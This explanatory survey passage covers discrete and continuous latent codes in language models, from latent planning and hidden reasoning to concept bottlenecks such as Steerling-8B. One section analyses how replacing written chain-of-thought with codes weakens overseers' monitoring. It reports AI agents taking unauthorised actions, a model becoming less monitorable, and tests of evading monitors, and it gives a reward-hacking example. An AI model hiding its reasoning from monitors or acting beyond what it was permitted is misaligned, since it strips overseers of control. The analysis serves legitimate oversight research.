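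The decoder probably used much less than that. The threshold is only an upper limit, and the divergence quickly fell below it and stayed there. When Fleuret compared thresholds from 1/4 bit to 2 bits, the losses differed by only about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, per token, although the largest threshold allowed 1.75 bits more than the smallest. This suggests that raising the threshold did little to improve prediction.

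The benchmark results are more encouraging. The table shows scores in per cent for ordinary models (left of each arrow) and Free Transformers with a half-bit threshold (right).

| Task | 1.5B, 47 billion tokens | 8B, 200 billion tokens | 8B, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 5.5 → 7.9 | 15.9 → 18.9 | 26.8 → 29.9 |
| MBPP (Python) | 11.2 → 14.8 | 27.8 → 30.6 | 42.8 → 44.0 |
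| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5 → 2.7 | 8.6 → 9.5 | 32.1 → 33.1 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 25.2 → 26.1 | 35.9 → 39.8 | 59.2 → 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.9 → 19.9 | 35.6 → 45.0 | 70.7 → 74.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 58.3 → 61.4 | 70.5 → 63.2 | 71.3 → 72.5 |
| RACE (harder reading exams) | 39.0 → 39.0 | 43.3 → 44.3 | 47.3 → 46.3 |
| ARC (easier science questions) | 59.6 → 59.2 | 67.7 → 66.5 | 72.1 → 71.1 |
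| Natural Questions (facts) | 8.1 → 7.3 | 18.1 → 16.7 | 24.8 → 24.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 20.5 → 19.0 | 44.0 → 44.3 | 58.3 → 57.7 |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the 1.5B model's 44% improvement amounts to four more solved problems, and the gain after a trillion tokens amounts to five. The 1.5B models score at or near chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which have four and five answer choices. At 200 billion tokens, the CommonsenseQA score rose from 29.2 at a threshold of 1/4 bit to 45.0 at 1/2 bit, then fell to 34.6 at 1 bit. No plausible benefit of a code would follow that pattern, so much of the variation is probably noise.

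The trillion-token run is better evidence, because Fleuret had already chosen half a bit before he ran it. The gains on the first five tasks in the table all persisted, including when he averaged the scores over the last third of training. On MMLU the average rose from 56.7 to 59.6, and on CommonsenseQA from 68.9 to 73.3. Of the 16 tasks he tested, eight improved and the other eight fell by no more than about a point. Recall of facts seems to be consistently weaker. Natural Questions scores were below the ordinary model's in nine of the ten comparisons across all sizes and thresholds.

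Fleuret's slides also report a trillion-token run with a 1-bit threshold. This model scored 34.7 on GSM8K, better than the half-bit model, but 26.2 on HumanEval+, below the ordinary model. Its most striking score was 81.4 on BoolQ, but its lead there is partly due to a weak final score for the ordinary model. Over the last third of training, it led by only 78.1 to 75.5.

Fleuret kept training settings tuned for the ordinary models, which should favour those models, though the extra layer gives his own slightly more computation. He reports that the performance curves were often unstable and that it's unclear how the method will perform at very large scale. *Explorative Modeling* (2026) cites the Free Transformer, but no replication or larger version seems to have appeared by November 2026. Other researchers have added latent variables in different ways. *Variational Neurons in Transformers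 for Language Modeling* (2026) samples them inside the feed-forward part of a transformer block, with a prior that depends on the activations there. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, fit latent vectors to each text with a separate, fast optimisation and update the decoder's weights slowly.

None of Fleuret's experiments tested whether a person can control the model through its codes. In the letter test, he fixed the codes without choosing what they would mean, and the benchmarks on real text measured only answer quality. The better Python scores might come from decisions the model makes in its codes, or from a side effect of training with an encoder.

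### Splitting a trained model by strategy

The Free Transformer is trained with its code from the first step. Altabaa and Lafferty start with a decoder that has already learned its task without a code, which makes collapse harder to avoid. A single transformer serves as both their router and generator. It consists of the trained base model plus small trainable adjustments to its weights. After reading a problem $x$, the router outputs a mean and a spread for each of the 64 numbers in $z$. A separate copy of the model is the encoder during training and reads both the problem and the solution $y$. The base model generates all the training solutions, because the aim is to reorganise what it already does.

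The standard VAE objective at $\beta = 1$ is equal to

$$-\log p(y\mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y)\big),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ averages the generator's predictions over the router's choices of $z$, and $p(z\mid x,y)$ is what Bayes' rule then implies about $z$ given the solution. The objective therefore asks for a good overall distribution of solutions and an accurate encoder. A generator that ignores $z$ can satisfy both demands perfectly, and the base model is already such a generator, so training starts next to a solution in which the code does nothing. In Altabaa and Lafferty's runs with this objective, the model kept writing valid solutions while the divergence between encoder and router collapsed.

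The paper on joint-embedding architectures gives a more optimistic account of context-dependent priors such as the router. In its setting, where a model predicts representations instead of words, the prior can move towards the encoder's distributions, so the encoder doesn't have to give up its information. A pretrained language model evidently needs stronger pressure to depend on the code.

### Weighting the surprising tokens

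Altabaa and Lafferty push the decoder to use the code by concentrating the loss on tokens that are hard for the base model to predict. Suppose the task is to add 3, 7, 2 and 8, and three strategies are equally common: working from the left, working from the right, and working in pairs. Solutions that work from the left or in pairs begin with 3 + 7, and those that work from the right begin with 8, so the first number is 3 with probability 2/3. After "3+7=10", the next number is equally likely to be 10, if the solution continues from the left, or 2, if it works in pairs. In a solution that works in pairs, the base model's surprisal (the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual token) would ideally be 0.58 bits at the first choice, 1 bit at the second, and zero everywhere else, because the other tokens follow by arithmetic. The total of 1.58 bits is $\log_2 3$, the information in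 a choice among three strategies.

If $b_t$ is the base model's surprisal at token $t$, the weights before rescaling are

$$\tilde{w}_t = \frac{b_t^{\gamma}}{\sum_s b_s^{\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the two choices in the example get weights of 0.37 and 0.63, and the arithmetic gets none. A rescaling step turns $\tilde{w}_t$ into $w_t$, so that the weighting doesn't change the base model's own total loss. The reconstruction term is then

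$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,y)}\Big[\sum_t a_t\,\big(-\log g(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})\big)\Big], \qquad a_t = \frac{\alpha}{T} + (1-\alpha)\,w_t ,$$

where $g$ is the generator, $T$ is the length of the solution, and $\alpha$ mixes in some equal weighting. Altabaa and Lafferty found that pure surprisal weighting left too little pressure on the predictable tokens, so that the model got somewhat worse at them.

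The constant $c$ is the base model's average loss per token. Without dividing by it, any saving would be tiny beside the KL term, because the base model predicts most tokens in such solutions almost perfectly. After the division, a generator that ignores $z$ scores 1 on average, and a score of 0.4 would mean the code removed 60% of the weighted loss. The full objective adds $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the encoder and the router.

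### Six tasks with known strategies

To check whether the codes match strategies, Altabaa and Lafferty built tasks where a program can recognise the strategy from the written solution.

| Task | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Adding four digits | from the left; from the right; in pairs |
| Sorting five digits | bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Crossing a 6 × 6 grid | right first; down first; alternating |
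| Solving $ax + b = c$ | subtract first; divide first; inverse operations |
| Converting a number to another base | repeated division; via binary; sum of powers |
| Adding two three-digit numbers | carrying from the right; partial sums from the left; rounding |

For example, $3x + 6 = 21$ can be solved through $3x = 15$ or through $x + 2 = 7$, and both give $x = 5$. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on a mixture of all the tasks and strategies. They then froze these models and trained the router and generator without strategy labels. A simple classifier could identify the strategy from the frozen models' activations, particularly at the tokens where the strategies diverge, so the activations contained this information before any code existed.

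They measure fidelity as the share of generated solutions that are valid and follow a recognised strategy. To measure transfer, they draw a code for one problem, generate a solution, reuse the code on another problem from the same task, and check whether both solutions follow the same strategy. If three strategies are equally common and the generator ignores its code, the two solutions will match a third of the time. To check separation, they test whether a simple classifier can predict the strategy from the router's codes.

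The standard objective gave high fidelity but low transfer. The new objective and its variants scored well on both measures at both model sizes. Reversing the weights to favour predictable tokens made transfer worse, which supports the paper's explanation that the surprising tokens carry the strategy. Across runs, transfer was also better when the weighted reconstruction loss was lower.

A further 504 training runs used models that had started from random weights, with $\beta$ at 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The standard objective did poorly at every setting, even though, according to the decomposition of the loss, putting information in the code should lower the loss whenever $\beta$ is below 1. The decomposition describes the best possible solution, which training may never reach if it starts near a solution that leaves the code unused. The new objective worked reliably once $\beta$ was small enough.

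A model could get full marks on both main scores, fidelity and transfer, while using only one strategy. If it always used merge sort, for example, it would write valid solutions and match its own strategy every time. This is unlikely here, because plots of the codes show separate regions for different strategies. But a high fidelity score doesn't establish that the new model uses each strategy as often as the old one did.

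### Codes that change their meaning

When one model learned all six tasks together, the same region of the code space could stand for different strategies in different tasks. A simple classifier couldn't tell the strategies apart using $z$ alone, but it could when also given the task. The transfer score doesn't detect this, because codes are reused only within one task.

Altabaa and Lafferty prove that information alone can't prevent such shifts. Suppose that code 1 means "from the left" for lists that begin with an even digit and "from the right" for lists that begin with an odd one, while code 2 means the reverse. On any given list, these codes carry exactly as much information about the solution as codes with constant meanings would, so $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the same. Training will tend to produce constant meanings only if they make the router and generator simpler to learn.

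An objective that rewards only information doesn't favour strategies over trivial details. If solutions came in eight equally common layouts and used three equally common strategies, a code for the layout would save 3 bits and a code for the strategy 1.58, so the objective would reward encoding the layout. Altabaa and Lafferty show that a preference for simple factorisations can in theory favour strategies instead, but they haven't connected this result to actual training. Their synthetic solutions vary little except in strategy, whereas ordinary prose also varies in length, formatting and tone.

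## Codes that the model chooses as plans and actions

Altabaa and Lafferty's router picks one code for a whole solution and is trained to reproduce what the base model already does. Planners from other researchers pick codes more often, sometimes one for every token, and learn to pick those that lead to better answers.

A code drawn from a planner's distribution $\pi(z \mid x)$, given the text $x$ so far, is closer to a plan than to the instruction a user gives by setting a code. If the resulting text is bad, the planner may have picked the wrong code, or the decoder may have carried out the right one badly.

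### Sixty-four actions

In reinforcement learning, a model writes something, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. A language model's choices are normally tokens, and Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 to choose from at every position. *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces these choices with 64 abstract actions. Its system, CoLA, adds several components to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and is trained in four steps.

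1. An "inverse dynamics" network reads the text so far and the next token, and picks one of 64 codebook entries as the action between them. The decoder, which the paper calls a language world model, receives the text so far and the action and has to predict the token. Llama's own weights stay fixed in this step.
2. A policy network learns to predict the action from the earlier text alone, because there is no next token to look at during generation.
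3. Fine-tuning adapts Llama's weights to a task, such as solving mathematics problems, while the decoder continues to receive actions.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and leaves the decoder alone.

After "The longest river in Africa is the", for example, the inverse network might see "Nile" and pick action 17. The decoder learns to write "Nile" given this text and action 17, and the policy learns to pick 17 from the text. During generation,

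$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\le t}), \qquad x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x}\; p(x \mid x_{\le t}, a_t),$$

so all the randomness is in the choice of action, and at most 64 different tokens can come next.

The actions are closer to word choices than to plans. With the action from the inverse network, the loss on held-out text is 0.45, compared with 1.77 for Llama alone, so one action removes about three-quarters of the uncertainty about the next token. Jia and colleagues found that one action favours programming terms such as "java", "python" and "ruby", another favours times and names, and most group words with similar meanings. An auditor would therefore learn little from a log of these actions that they couldn't learn from the text.

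The inverse network receives the next token as input, so its actions can also reveal the answer. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on mathematics with these actions, it solved 25.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When they used actions from the policy instead, it solved 41.0%. The table compares the version fine-tuned with the policy's actions to an ordinary Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the same data.

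| MATH-500 score (%) | Ordinary Llama | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| With tree search | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| With tree search that skips ahead | 63.0 | 68.2 |

Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points for CoLA and 2.2 for ordinary Llama. CoLA was therefore already ahead before that stage, and these figures don't show that actions are easier to reinforce than tokens.

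The tree search results are better evidence for the smaller set of choices. Tree search tries many continuations and extends the most promising ones. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the attempts, which probably explains most of the rise from about 40% to over 60% for both models. In the last row, a network also estimates the value of each choice, so the search can skip ahead wherever the estimates look reliable. This helped only CoLA, perhaps because values are easier to learn for 64 actions than for 128,000 tokens.

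Random actions also produced more varied text than ordinary sampling from Llama, measured by how much several continuations of the same passage differed. CoLA scored higher than Llama on two tests in which a model acts in a simulated text environment, both before and after reinforcement learning. On familiar tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, CoLA's score rose from 75.7 to 77.9 after reinforcement learning, while ordinary Llama's stayed at 68.6.

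Freezing the decoder also limits the damage a bad reward can do. Jia and colleagues trained both models to maximize the score from an imperfect reward model, without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The ordinary model learned to answer almost everything with a request for clarification. When told to translate a French sentence about reading a book, it asked what "read a book" meant, while CoLA translated the sentence. Training could change which actions CoLA's policy picked, but not what the decoder did with them.

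### A code before each reasoning step

A code that covers a whole step can more easily serve as a plan. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) put special tokens before each step to mark its type. They tried three ways to assign types to the steps in training solutions: by the arithmetic operation in the step, by clustering the model's activations, and with a small autoencoder. They then fine-tuned models to write both the planning tokens and the steps, so a model chooses the type of each step before writing it.

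The best version of the planning tokens raised accuracy on three mathematics tests by an average of 3.3 points across three models, but part of that gain did not come from planning. As a control, Wang, Caccia and colleagues put the same tokens before every step, so the tokens carried no information about the step. On Phi 1.5, the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17.6% with the identical tokens and to 17.8% with the best planning tokens. The extra positions apparently gave the model more room to compute. On Llama 2 13B, with a question-answering test included, average accuracy was 40.7% without added tokens, 42.2% with identical tokens and 43.9% with the best planning tokens, so the type of step did matter for that model.

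The autoencoder worked best with about five types of step, and accuracy fell slightly with ten. Types that people could name did worse than the learned ones. On the 13B model, the learned types raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.6% to 50.6%, while tokens for the four arithmetic operations lowered it to 41.9%.

*iCLP* (Chen and Niu, 2026) builds richer codes from written plans. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, splits correct solutions into steps and writes a short plan for each step. An autoencoder then compresses every plan into six entries from a codebook of 2,048, which hold at most 66 bits. Finally, a smaller model learns to write six codes before each step and then the step itself in ordinary language. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5 7B solved. The HumanEval scores come from models trained on CodeContests.

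| Training | MATH | GSM8K | CodeContests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 53.0 |
| Steps with written plans | 57.4 | 87.3 | 19.4 | 56.5 |
| Steps with coded plans (iCLP) | 74.3 | 90.1 | 26.7 | 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 91.7 | 19.2 | 53.2 |

The coded plans beat the written ones on every test, and they beat reinforcement learning on programming but not on mathematics. Chen and Niu suggest that written plans lead the model into errors of detail, whereas codes keep only what similar plans have in common. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same solutions without plans, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from planning.

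Chen and Niu also report a 10% saving in tokens over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but their measurements are mixed. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, iCLP used 20% fewer tokens with a 0.5B model and 7% fewer with a 7B model. On MATH, it used 13% more with the 0.5B model and 22% more with the 7B model. Averaged over the four comparisons, it used about 2% more.

### Codes instead of written steps

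Larger savings require removing the written steps. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* with a method called Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR). To build its vocabulary, they render about a million written solutions as images. An encoder made for reading documents compresses each image into a short series of vectors, and vector quantisation replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codebook entries. A decoder learns to recover the written solution from these entries.

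A language model then learns to use the codes in three stages:

- **Alignment.** The model's weights stay fixed, and small added layers learn to map the codes into its space, using examples in which the codes of a solution precede its text.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model learns to read a problem, write codes, and then give the answer. In parallel, the separate decoder keeps learning to translate the codes into text, without influencing the model.
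- **Reinforcement learning.** The model earns a reward for a correct answer and a small one for the right format. It earns a further reward if a frozen language model reaches the correct answer from the problem and the translated codes.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the average number of codes or reasoning tokens in brackets. The first four rows are for Qwen3 4B, and the last is for an 8B model that also accepts images.

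| Test | No reasoning | Codes | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 62.2 (6.5) | 83.1 (119.8) |
| GSM-Hard, the same problems with larger numbers | 9.2 | 19.3 (7.0) | 52.3 (189.4) |
| SVAMP | 69.4 | 72.3 (3.8) | 82.9 (53.7) |
| MultiArith | 86.3 | 97.8 (4.3) | 98.5 (57.6) |
| MATH-500 | 33.5 | 54.0 (29.5) | 69.4 (310.6) |

On the first four tests, the codes are about a nineteenth as long as the written steps, and average accuracy is 62.9%, compared with 79.2% for written steps. That is still well above CoLaR, the best previous hidden-reasoning method in the comparison on Qwen3 4B, which averaged 47.3%, slightly worse than no reasoning. The gap between codes and written reasoning is widest on GSM-Hard, perhaps because so few codes can't reliably represent large numbers. With a 2B model, the codes scored higher than written reasoning on MATH-500, with 34.0% against 29.2%,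 but only the coded version had reinforcement learning, and the two were level before that stage.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes PLaT, which has no codebook. Its planner produces a series of continuous vectors, each computed from the problem and the vectors before it. A separate decoder can turn each vector into up to eight tokens of text, but this text never goes back into the planner. DLR's codes, by contrast, are tokens that the model takes as input as it continues generating.

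On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, PLaT's first answer was right 36.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for written reasoning and 54.6% for CODI, an earlier method that uses continuous vectors. With 128 attempts per problem, PLaT found the correct answer at least once for 80.6% of the problems, more than CODI's 72.4% but less than written reasoning's 93.2%. PLaT could therefore supply candidates to a program that can recognise a correct answer. With GPT-2, it also took 32% less time per question than written reasoning, partly because it can skip decoding most of the intermediate text.

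The planner always produces the same vectors for a given problem, so all the variety in the decoded text comes from the decoder. When Wang, Peng and colleagues decoded each vector ten times, they got 4.6 different texts on average and judged 4.3 of them compatible with a correct solution. Someone inspecting the plan would have several plausible readings and no way to tell which, if any, describes what the planner computed. The researchers acknowledge that the usefulness of these readings for auditing "remains unverified".

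### What written reasoning gives an overseer

CoLA, planning tokens and iCLP add codes to text that the model still writes. DLR and PLaT can go from problem to answer without showing any steps, so overseers would lose the text they now read.

That text is valuable because the model uses it to work through problems. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a network can do only so much in one step of computation, so it solves a hard problem by writing down an intermediate result and taking it in again as input. If a model needs to write in order to plan something complicated, an overseer can read the plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, made the case for monitoring this text. Its subtitle calls such monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity". OpenAI's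 chief scientist was among the co-authors, and the paper asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break the case for chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and the text must be readable and reflect the actual computation. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour in the text, and must do better with it than with the model's actions alone. Replacing the text with codes breaks the first condition, and the other four depend on it.

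There is some evidence that monitoring written reasoning can catch misbehaviour. After OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said its monitor for written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. There is stronger evidence that this kind of monitoring is fragile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, and Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman add that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible.

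Astra still reasons in writing. Press reports attributed the change to a design that repeats some of the network's layers, which lets the model do more before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Most of Astra's worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that it hides messages in innocent-looking text. No developer of a leading model is known to have replaced written reasoning with hidden reasoning.

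Codes should therefore be compared with written reasoning as it is, which is an imperfect record. If models can do more without writing, their written reasoning will show less of how they reach their answers, even if nobody adopts codes. But this doesn't make codes a better record, and DLR's nineteenfold saving gives developers a commercial reason to adopt them.

### What a translated code proves

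The best reply to the objection is that discrete codes can be translated. DLR's decoder turns them into readable steps, and the arithmetic is right in many of the printed examples. In one problem, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The translation reaches the correct number, 540, but says he runs "180 miles in a sprint". In another problem, the translation changes Eliza's name to Ethan. Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential.

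A third example is harder to dismiss. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to keep, and it yields 2,256,855 lemons a year at $1.50 each. The model is asked when the tree starts to make money, and it correctly answers after one year. The translation of its codes multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135 and then multiplies 135 by 12, which does not lead to that answer. Chang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise in the translation. Another explanation is that the model worked out the answer from the problem itself, which it can still read after writing the codes.

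The decoder sees only the codes, not the problem, so the 90 and the 1.5 in its translation almost certainly came from the codes. But the codes can carry this information without the model using it. When Chang and colleagues kept only the first four codes, average accuracy on the four school-level tests fell from 63.2% to 50.8%, so the model depends on something at the removed positions. This might be the content of the codes or just the extra computation, as with the identical planning tokens that helped Phi 1.5.

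A translation also can't show that the codes contain no other information. The decoder learned from ordinary mathematical solutions, so it will tend to produce an ordinary solution from any codes it receives. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it changes the model while the decoder and the codebook stay fixed. The model could start using a code in a new way, and the decoder would still translate it as before. The reward for useful translations only weakly discourages this, because the language model that checks the translation also sees the problem and may solve it without the translation.

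Written reasoning can mislead too. A model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, use the written tokens for computation that the words don't describe, or hide information in its choice of words. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the links from computation to text and from text to monitor as separate, each with its own limits. Codes add a third link, from code to translation, which also needs its own evidence.

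One of the tests that Davies and Bearman describe for written reasoning could help check whether a text translation of DLR's codes is complete. Researchers reword a model's reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and check whether the model still solves the problem. If it does worse, the exact wording carried something that a reader would miss. For DLR, researchers could translate the codes into text, turn the text back into codes, and let the model continue from those. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the translation had left out something the model needed, provided that the same round trip preserved the codes of ordinary written solutions. Chang and colleagues did not run such a test.

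## Named concepts inside the network

A model that writes DLR's codes may still get the answer from the problem itself. Other researchers put the code inside the network, in a layer that every prediction has to pass through. This layer, called a bottleneck, rewrites the activations as a combination of entries from a fixed list, and the next step of the computation uses that combination.

### A codebook at every layer

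Tamkin, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuned networks with a bottleneck at each layer. A VQ-VAE replaces a vector with one codebook entry, but their layers pick a small set $S$ of entries and pass on the sum:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{i \in S} e_i .$$

With a codebook of 1,000 entries, a layer can produce 1,000 different activations if it picks one entry, and about 166 million if it picks three and adds them together. Even so, the bottleneck usually cut the information in an activation vector by a factor of more than 100. The accuracy of next-token predictions typically fell by less than 5%.

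Tamkin and colleagues wanted to undo superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They first used a finite-state machine as a test, a system that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. It had far more states than the network had neurons. According to the conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), the states ended up with distinct codes, and switching on a state's code made the network behave as if the machine were in that state. Because the researchers knew the true states, they could check the codes against them.

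They then trained transformers with up to 410 million parameters on two collections of natural text. Some codes were active on months of the year, others on punctuation or negative emotions. Switching on the code for dragons made the network write about dragons most of the time, and other codes changed the gender of its pronouns. But people had to work out the meaning of each code after training, as they do with SAE features. Someone who wants text about tenancy law can use this method only if the network happens to have learned a code for it.

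### Concepts with names from the start

In a concept bottleneck, people fix the list of concepts before training. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, one function turns the input $x$ into a score for each named concept, and a second predicts the answer $y$ from those scores alone:

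$$x \longrightarrow c \longrightarrow y .$$

A film review classifier might score a review on "praises the acting" and "complains about the length", then predict the verdict from those two scores. Training such a model requires labels for the concepts as well as the final answer, with a loss for each.

Sun and colleagues brought concept bottlenecks to large language models in 2025. Shani's *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites their work as a sign that researchers have begun to treat concepts as part of a language model's core structure. Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to supply the concepts for classifying three collections of texts. For one collection of news articles, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a general language model.

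A longer list would still leave things out, and a text generator needs all the details that a classifier can discard. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues therefore gave generative models a second channel, $u$, with no labels:

$$x \longrightarrow (c, u) \longrightarrow y .$$

An extra loss pushed the directions in $u$ to be perpendicular to those of the named concepts so that the two channels would hold different information. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, extends this design to tens of thousands of named concepts.

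### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and described it in the announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), as the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen and colleagues at the company published the full account in August. All the figures for Steerling below are the company's own.

Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for the purpose, so the company built one with a system called Atlas, in three steps.

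1. **Tagging.** Software cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically of 150 to 256 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged each chunk for matters such as topic, purpose and tone. A passage on the odds of finding a rare Pokémon got tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. **Merging.** A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should land together. Filters removed about 17,000 incoherent groups, the language model named the rest, and further steps merged near-duplicates.
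3. **Annotation.** A smaller network learned to predict the concepts in a chunk and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are topics, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and eight categories relevant to alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts because the training text contained so much of it.

The labels are rough. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each concept was present in its chunk (2 is weakly, 3 is moderately). Concepts from the original tags averaged 3.50, and those from the final annotator averaged 2.94. The rater was the same Mistral model that wrote the tags, though people rated small samples slightly higher than it did.

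### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a block-causal diffusion model, not a GPT-style decoder. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the network repeatedly fills in the position it can predict most confidently, using the current block and all earlier ones. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several tokens. The concept module also fits a GPT-style decoder, and they tested that combination in smaller models.

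The module comes after the last of the 32 layers, just below the output layer. It writes the final activation vector $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\hat{k}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\hat{u}} \;+\; \varepsilon .$$

Each named concept has a learned direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at every position. The second sum does the same for 101,196 "discovered" concepts that training creates without labels. The rest, $\varepsilon$, is the residual pathway. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a vector $W_y$ to get the score of token $y$, so the score splits in the same way:

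$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y .$$

Suppose a text has reached "The landlord kept the", and the next token is either "deposit" or "dog". With two named concepts and one discovered concept, the scores might split like this:

| Source | "deposit" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law, strength 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Pets, strength 0.2 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
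| Discovered concept, strength 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Residual pathway | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.5 | 1.0 |

The softmax gives "deposit" a probability of 97%. If a user sets tenancy law to zero, the totals become 0.9 for "deposit" and 1.9 for "dog", and the probability of "deposit" drops to 27%. The score of "dog" rises, a change the user did not ask for, because tenancy law had been lowering it.

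Madsen and colleagues found this side effect in Steerling, where subtracting a concept for academic publishing promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract a concept's contribution only where it raises a token's score. In the example, that leaves scores of 0.9 for "deposit" and 1.0 for "dog", which gives "deposit" a probability of just under one half. To suppress a concept more thoroughly, Steerling also pushes the activations in earlier layers away from the concept's direction.

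The split is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so it would be exact even if the directions $K_i$ were random. An edit at this point works only if the program holds $\varepsilon$ fixed, since recomputing it would put back what the edit removed. Whether the named concepts matter to the output depends on training and can't be derived from the algebra.

The split also covers only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers below it compute $h$ in the usual opaque way, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. A sum of concepts also doesn't record how they relate. The tenancy law concept could be equally strong whether the landlord kept the tenant's deposit or the tenant kept the landlord's keys, but a meaning graph would show the difference. Shani makes the general point that explicit concepts need not combine according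 to reusable rules.

### Keeping the parts apart

Steerling's main training loss adds four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} .$$

The first is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden tokens. The second trains the strengths of the named concepts to match the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk without marking the words that express the concept, so the module combines its estimates $k_t$ for the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

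$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93, so one confident token is enough.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the concepts labelled as present. The better they do this, the less is left for the residual pathway. The independence loss penalises covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, because the discovered concepts might otherwise duplicate the named ones. This penalty catches linear overlap but can miss nonlinear dependence.

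Another danger is leakage, in which a concept carries information beyond what its name describes. The strength for "sports" might also encode gender because that helps to predict the next word. To counter this, training often feeds the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the network's own estimates. In small models, Madsen and colleagues tried phasing this substitution out early. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept favours match its name. The average was about 2.6 out of 5 with the early phase-out and 3.7 when half of the substitutions continued. Steerling's training kept half of the substitutions through pretraining and phased them out in mid-training, a shorter second stage.

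The program also randomly drops the residual pathway during training, 10% of the time in pretraining and 30% afterwards, so that the output layer can't rely on it. From mid-training on, each position uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts.

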